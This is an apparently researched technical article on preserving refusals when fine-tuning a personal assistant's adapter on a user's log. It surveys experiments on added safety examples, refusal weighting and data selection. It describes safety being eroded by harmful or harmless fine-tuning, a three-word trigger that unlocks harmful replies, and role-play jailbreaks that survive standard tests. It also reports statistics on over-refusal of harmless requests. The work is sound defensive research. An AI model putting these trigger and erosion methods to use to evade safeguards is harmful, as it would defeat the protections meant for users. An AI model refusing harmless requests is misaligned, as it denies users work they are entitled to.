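If a log contains too few refusals, the provider can add some from public datasets that pair thousands of harmful requests with safe replies. In recent experiments, one added example per hundred kept some small chat models fairly safe during fine-tuning on harmless data, but examples from a badly chosen dataset were worse than adding none. The provider can also give more weight to the refusals already in the log. Researchers have studied such weighting mainly in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so it is less clear how well it works for refusals.

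### The first test on a safety-trained model

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues added refusals to Alpaca by mixing in safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture for one pass. Before this training, 5.5% of the model's replies to harmful requests received the worst harmfulness rating.

| Safety examples added to Alpaca | Replies with the worst rating | Mean harmfulness score |
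|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 2.47 |
| 250 | 21.8% | 2.00 |
| 500 | 19.7% | 1.89 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 1.99 |

The first 250 examples, about 0.5% of the data, prevented just over a third of the damage. The next 750 made no clear difference, since a rate near 20% measured on 330 requests is uncertain by about four points either way. The researchers think the model stayed less safe than before because its original safety training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. They suggest that imitating a few refusals may not achieve as much. They left the effect on usefulness for later work.

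Refusals in the training data also partly offset openly harmful answers. After training on 100 such answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of reply 91.8% of the time. Adding 100 refusals to the training data cut this to 23.0%.

However, a model can learn to refuse only the kind of request that a test contains. Qi, Zeng and colleagues added the same three words to 100 harmful requests, paired them with harmful answers, and mixed in 100 refusals of requests without those words. The trained model gave the worst kind of reply to 4.2% of plain harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the three words followed the request. A personal log could accidentally have a similar effect if its user always gets past refusals with the same role-play prompt. Added refusals might then make the assistant look safe in a standard test while that prompt still worked.

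### One safety example per hundred

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained LoRA adapters for three chat models on seven harmless tasks, including school maths, medical exam questions, code and translation. Each task had roughly 7,000 to 10,000 training examples. For every hundred of these, they added one safety example from either BeaverTails or Aegis, two public safety datasets. The table shows the attack success rate, averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

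| Safety examples added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, refusals balanced by category | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx selection | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals balanced by category | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx selection | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

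Adding random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the Llama model's attack success rate. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples, and a random draw probably includes some harmful answers. But that can't easily explain the third row, where a classifier selected refusals of harmful requests and the Llama and Qwen models still did slightly worse than with no safety examples. Either the classifier let many bad replies through or some real refusals were poor training examples.

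With Aegis, even randomly chosen examples helped all three models, and more elaborate selection methods added only a few points, so the choice of dataset matters more here than the choice of examples within it. Picking the longest replies worked badly with both datasets, giving the Llama model a rate of 50% or more, perhaps because a long reply to a harmful request is less likely to be a refusal.

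Adding the safety examples usually changed task accuracy by no more than about two points. The Llama model solved 66.5% of school maths problems with the DataRx selection and 66.2% without any safety examples. Mistral's accuracy fell somewhat more, from 54.4% to 51.2% with the BeaverTails selection.

The benefit varied by main task, which the averages don't show. Random Aegis examples cut the Llama model's attack success rate from 16.5% to 1.8% when the main task was a multiple-choice test of common sense, but only from 28.5% to 21.8% for code and from 14.0% to 12.0% for translation. Personal logs contain long written answers, so they are more like the code and translation data. Part of the gain on multiple-choice tasks may come from the judge, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama Guard often flags harmless one-letter replies as unsafe. If the added refusals only stop the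 model from answering harmful requests with a single letter, its score improves without making it safer.

### Refusals that the model still needs to learn

To find out which refusals help most, Zhang and colleagues gave each model harmful requests from Aegis and sorted them by whether the model already refused. They then trained the model on one group or the other, using the same stock refusal as the target for every request. In all three models, training on the requests that the model had answered unsafely led to a lower attack success rate than training on those it had already refused.

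The earlier one-logit calculation gives the same ordering, because a refusal moves the model most when the model would probably have answered.

DataRx turns this into a score. It compares the model's internal state after a reply with the average state after 100 known refusals, $C_r$, and after 100 known harmful answers, $C_c$:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\bigl[\cos(h^l, C_r^l) - \cos(h^l, C_c^l)\bigr]$$

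Here $h^l$ is the state at layer $l$ for request $x$ with reply $y$, and $L$ is the number of layers. The final score of a safety example is $R(x,y_{\text{safe}}) - R(x,y_{\text{own}})$, the refusal strength of the dataset's reply minus that of the model's own reply. This score is nearly the opposite of the DataShield score, which measures how far a logged answer would move the model towards complying. A provider would need to rank a safety dataset only once per starting model and could reuse the selection for every user.

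### Weighting the refusals in the log

Giving the $i$-th reply a weight $w_i$ changes the training loss to

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on that reply. In a log with 1,980 answers and 20 refusals, answers with a weight of 1 and refusals with a weight of 99 contribute equally, because $20 \times 99 = 1{,}980$. That assumes the loss is an average within each reply. If every token counts equally, refusals as short as GPT-4 Turbo's would need a weight of about 485 to match answers of average length, and refusals as short as GPT-3.5 Turbo's would need about 2,900.

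Equal totals are a poor goal, though. In the earlier example, the starting model refused each ordinary request with probability 0.01 and each of the 20 difficult ones with probability 0.9. If training shifts every refusal logit by the same amount, the weight determines where the two groups settle:

| Weight on each refusal | Difficult requests refused | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 0.3% |
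| 9.9 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 99 | 97% | 3.2% |

A weight of about ten is enough to keep the model where it started. Raising the weight to 99 gains seven points on the difficult requests but makes the assistant refuse about 64 of the 1,980 ordinary ones instead of 20. If the starting model almost never refuses ordinary requests, as seems likely, the log pushes refusal down less and a smaller weight would be enough.

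Giving the remaining refusals more weight can also undo a known deletion. In the earlier example, random deletion multiplied the ideal odds of refusing by about 0.095, so a weight of $1/0.095$, or about 10.5, restores them. Weighting can't help if every refusal was removed from the log, because there are none left to weight.

Large weights also make training uneven. With 2,000 replies and batches of 16, one pass takes 125 steps, and at most 20 of them include a refusal. In a batch with 15 answers and one refusal at a weight of 99, the refusal carries 87% of the weight. The model therefore takes many steps on ordinary answers and a few large steps mostly on a single refusal. When training code caps the size of an update, as it often does, a weight of 99 may have a much smaller effect than the formula implies.

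### Why weights can stop mattering

Class weights can lose their effect when a large network trains for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained classifiers with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the result eventually looked the same as without weights.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this result theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Their explanation depends on the network being able to separate the classes in its training data. Roughly, if the network can fit every example almost perfectly, every loss can approach zero, and multiplying a loss near zero by 99 changes little. The weights then mostly affect how quickly the network learns each example.

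Contradictory examples prevent this. Suppose that the same input appears many times in a log and the assistant refused it in a share $r$ of cases. No model can fit all of those replies, and the best probability of refusing depends on the weight $w$ however long training lasts:

$$q = \frac{w\,r}{w\,r + 1 - r}$$

In a personal log, however, the input includes the whole conversation so far, so exact repeats are rare. In the lock example from the first section, a model can learn both to decline the question when it comes without an explanation and to answer it when it comes with one. Giving the refusal a weight of 1 or 99 would eventually lead to the same behaviour on those two inputs, though perhaps to different behaviour on requests that fall between them.

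Stopping training early preserves the effect of the class weights, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, preserves at least part of it. Byrd and Lipton call it perplexing that the effect of the class weights then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't help. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, also restored some of the effect.

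None of these results concerns refusals. An adapter trained for one or two passes on a user's log probably won't fit every reply perfectly, so weighting the refusals should still matter. After ten passes, it may have fitted the 20 refusals so well that a higher weight adds nothing. A provider could check by comparing adapters trained with and without the extra weight after each pass, to see whether an early difference fades.

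### Memorising twenty refusals

A weight of 99 has much the same effect as copying each refusal 99 times. The model might memorise the 20 refused requests and still answer similar ones, or memorise the wording of the refusal and use it everywhere.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) studied the wording of refusals. They trained Llama 3 8B on a mixture of harmless and harmful requests, with the same refusal as the target for every harmful one. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced the refusal almost perfectly, even for harmful requests it hadn't seen. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly, so it may be learning to attach a string to anything harmful without learning much about why it should refuse.

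A model can easily lose the habit of refusing. In one of their tests, a Mistral model learned to refuse from examples based on Sorry-Bench and was then fine-tuned on harmless data. When the examples used stock refusals, its rate of harmful replies rose from 24% before the harmless fine-tuning to 87% after it. When the examples explained what was wrong with each request, the rate rose from 11% to 70%. The tailored replies kept the rate lower at both points, but they didn't prevent most of the increase.

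This experiment started from a base model, so a safety-trained assistant may retain its refusals better. The order of training still matters for a personal assistant because a provider may update the same adapter every month. If only the first month's training includes refusals, later updates could weaken the assistant's tendency to refuse, so including some refusals in every update would be safer.

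For a provider with only 20 logged refusals, adding refusals of other requests would probably work better than giving those 20 more weight. New examples cover more subjects and can vary in wording. They also avoid the privacy problem of training an adapter to reproduce the user's most sensitive conversations.

### Learning a weight for each reply

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a trainer can learn them from a separate set of safe examples. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, look for weights on the $N$ fine-tuning examples that lead to a low loss on $M$ safe ones:

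$$\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell_j^{\text{safe}}\bigl(\hat\theta_w\bigr)\quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta_w \text{ minimises } \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

The second expression is ordinary weighted training, with weight $w_i$ on example $i$. The first adjusts those weights so that the trained model also predicts the safe examples well. In effect, this lowers the weight of examples that a model fits poorly when it must also fit the safe data. SEAL then filters the data, keeping only the examples with the highest weights.

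Shen and colleagues tested SEAL, a method for selecting training data, on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. They used GPT-4 to compare each trained Llama 3 8B chat model's replies to harmful requests with those of a model trained on the whole mixture. GPT-4 judged the SEAL model's replies better 69% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on a random selection of the same size and 64% for one trained on the whole mixture plus 2–3% safety examples. Combining SEAL with added safety examples gave the best result, 77%.

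The gain mostly disappeared when the training data were harmless. After training Llama 2's chat model on 49,900 harmless examples, Shen and colleagues found a preference rate of 52.6% for SEAL and 53.5% for random selection on the same harmful requests. They also saw no advantage from adding safety examples in this setting, whereas Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured an improvement with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. The two groups used different models and measures, and a preference rate doesn't measure how often a model refuses. Still, SEAL looks more useful for a log with conflicting answers than for one with only harmless requests.

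Part of the benefit may come from training on less data. In a test with another model, Merlinite 7B, keeping a random 20% of the mixture improved safety by 15.2%, about the same as keeping the 20% that SEAL ranked highest. SEAL did better than random selection when each kept 80%.

In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) keep the weights in use throughout training and update them together with the model. They report an average improvement of more than 50% over earlier defences on datasets ranging from 0% to 100% harmful examples. They also train a small network to predict the weight of a new example, so a provider wouldn't have to start again each time the user's log grows.

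Both methods may give too little weight to harmless personal replies. To save memory, SEAL's usual version assumes that a model trained on the log alone would fit every reply perfectly, and Hu and colleagues make the same approximation. As a result, the higher an example's loss under the safety-aware model, the less weight it gets, whatever caused the loss. A harmful answer may have a high loss, but so may a reply full of family names and private jokes. The provider should therefore read some of the lowest-weighted replies before trusting either method with a log.

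### Weighting tokens

A single reply can contain both useful and unsafe text. Li, Liu and colleagues (*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, 2026) compare the loss on each token under two models, one with degraded safety and one trained to be useful, and remove the tokens that look unsafe. They report better safety and better task performance than methods that remove whole examples. With a personal log, a provider might use this method to keep the friendly part of a long reply and remove the part that complies with a bad request.

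*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a method that needs no refusals in the log. It finds the words whose probabilities differ most between a base model and its safety-trained version, then penalises changes to those probabilities during fine-tuning, with a larger penalty for words that matter more to safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues constrained the first five tokens of a reply with a similar aim, but this failed to protect Llama 2 during training on dialogue summaries, so a provider would need to test the 2026 method on chat data.

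*Every Sample Counts* (2026) replaces fixed weights with limits on the model's probability of refusing. The model learns from harmless examples but must keep that probability high for each unsafe request and low for each safe one. The usual method raises the weight on a limit while the model violates it and lowers the weight once the model meets the limit, which would avoid having to guess between weights of 10 and 99. But the limits didn't generalize well to new requests when the researchers used a dataset of about 30,000 examples, and they moved to a larger one. Twenty logged refusals alone are unlikely to be enough for this method.

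### The cost in refused harmless requests

Adding refusals tends to make a model decline more harmless requests. In the *DataRx* experiments with school maths, better safety generally came with more over-refusal. Kim and Kim saw the same effect when they taught a Llama base model with stock refusal phrases. With 256 safety examples, the model answered 46% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, but with 2,048 it answered only 18%. The larger set barely improved safety, because the model already complied with only 2–3% of harmful requests after training on the smaller one.

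A user's log contains thousands of harmless answers, but Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that ordinary answers can be surprisingly poor at keeping a model from learning to refuse harmless requests. They argue that training a model to refuse "Explain the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet" also teaches it to refuse other requests about filing cabinets, or ones that start with "Explain the steps". To counter this, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request to remove the harmful intent but keep everything else, and trained the model to answer the rewritten version.

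They compared 248 of these matched requests with about 22,000 Alpaca examples. The table gives the results for a Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before training | Refusals plus Alpaca | Refusals plus matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| General user requests refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Difficult borderline requests refused (OrBench) | 17% | almost 100% | 59% |
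| Harmful requests not refused (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2% |

The matched requests worked far better, with about one-ninetieth as much harmless data. Over-refusal still ended well above its starting level in most tests, although the paper's text describes it as falling below that level. The high starting figure for harmful requests shows that the model was "uncensored", meaning someone had already trained it not to refuse. A safety-trained model would need less training to refuse, and its over-refusal might rise less.

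Surprisingly, a model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers refused almost every maths problem. The loss multiplies the refusal part by $\alpha$ and the harmless part by $1-\alpha$. If the training code averages each part first, a few hundred refusals can count as much as thousands of answers, which may explain the result. The experiment would then also be evidence of the risk of large refusal weights. In another test, the model refused all of the rewritten harmless requests when $\alpha$ was 1, which leaves no harmless training, and 71% when $\alpha$ was 0.2.

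### Mining the model's own failures

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the same drawback in safety-trained models. They took 5,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised with role-play or other tricks, and had Llama 3 8B's chat model answer each one 64 times. For 2,388 of them, the model gave both safe and unsafe replies. They trained an adapter on the half of these prompts that drew unsafe replies most often, using the model's own safe replies as the targets.

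| Adapter trained on | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-like requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Own replies to ordinary requests | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half plus as many harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus as many harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

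Training on the hardest jailbreaks alone made the model refuse nearly a third of plain harmless requests, which few users would accept in a personal assistant. Mixing in an equal number of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, paired with the model's own answers, more than halved that rate. The model kept most of the improvement in safety, but still refused about three times as many plain requests as it had before the training. Choosing the hardest jailbreaks instead of a random half made the model safer, but also made it refuse more of the harmless look-alikes.

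The second row of the table is a useful test of regenerated logs, because the model trained only on its own answers to ordinary requests. In theory, this should barely affect refusal, and the rate of successful jailbreaks did change little. But on a separate set of plainly harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. For a smaller Llama model, it rose from 8.0% to 10.6% on the plainly harmful requests and fell from 20.1% to 11.8% on the jailbreaks. Regenerating every reply in a log may therefore not fully preserve refusal.

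Gupta and colleagues' training data didn't include a user's conversations. The same refusals would probably cause less over-refusal but also improve safety less if they were mixed into a large log.

### A separate adapter for refusals

A provider could also keep refusal training separate from training on the log by putting it in its own adapter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained adapters only on 4,000 safe replies to jailbreaks. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of new jailbreaks from 18.3% to 0.5%. The model's maths score went from 45.8% to 45.6%, and its open conversation score from 7.43 to 7.31 out of 10. When they trained all the weights on the same replies plus 12,000 general examples, 15.3% of the jailbreaks still succeeded and the maths score fell to 42.0%.

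Mou and colleagues argue that their adapter changes the model in directions that hardly overlap with those used for its other abilities. However, exam and conversation scores can miss over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues also used adapters. After training on safe replies alone, theirs refused most harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. *Safety Offset Learning* reports that training on refusals alone, with either one wording or 154, made the model refuse so indiscriminately that its perfect safety scores were meaningless.

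Researchers also disagree about which models suit this method. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that even the smallest possible LoRA adapter could teach refusal to models trained for step-by-step reasoning without much loss of reasoning ability. They report that the method did not work well for an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the kind Mou and colleagues had used successfully.

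A personal assistant would need two adapters at once, so each affected weight matrix would be

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{user}} + \Delta W_{\text{refusal}}$$

where $W_0$ is the starting model's matrix. The provider could train the refusal adapter once and use it for every user. But that adapter learned to correct the starting model, and it may not correct whatever a particular user's adapter has changed. Mou and colleagues did add several rounds of refusal training one after another, and safety kept improving, but that is different from combining refusals with a user's log. Gradual harm from the log could also leave an adapter that works in the first month too weak a year later.

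### A test with four versions of one log

A provider could compare the main remedies by training four adapters from the same starting model on the same user's log.

| Version | Training data |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | Every logged reply, with equal weight |
| Filtered | The log without answers that the starting model would often refuse |
| Reweighted | Every logged reply, with a weight of about 10 on policy refusals |
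| Added refusals | Every logged reply, plus one refusal per hundred and an equal number of matched harmless requests with answers |

All four versions should use the same learning rate and number of training steps. Otherwise the filtered version could look safer just because it trained for less time. If the log has no policy refusals, the provider can leave out the reweighted version, because it is identical to the unchanged one.

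Each adapter and the starting model then need three scores. The first is the attack success rate on several hundred harmful requests from a different source than the added refusals. Some should open a conversation, others should follow a long harmless chat from the log, and a few should include any phrases the user has relied on to get past refusals. With 500 requests and rates around 10%, a difference of less than about four points between two adapters could easily be chance, so it would help to repeat the training with different random seeds.

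The second score is the share of harmless but borderline requests that the assistant refuses. A standard set of these requests is a good start, but the provider should add some that are close to the user's own subjects, such as questions about safe doses if the user is a nurse.

The third score measures how well the assistant does its personal tasks, using held-back conversations or a blind choice by the user. The held-back set should leave out answers the assistant should have refused to give, because including them would give the unchanged version credit for predicting the behaviour that the other three versions are meant to prevent.

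The results would also help explain the damage. If the unchanged version loses refusals and the filtered one doesn't, the conflicting answers probably caused the loss. If both lose them equally, the harmless conversations are the more likely cause, and the provider should consider the version with added refusals. If the reweighted version does better at first but loses its advantage after several passes, that would suggest that Byrd and Lipton's finding applies to refusals too.
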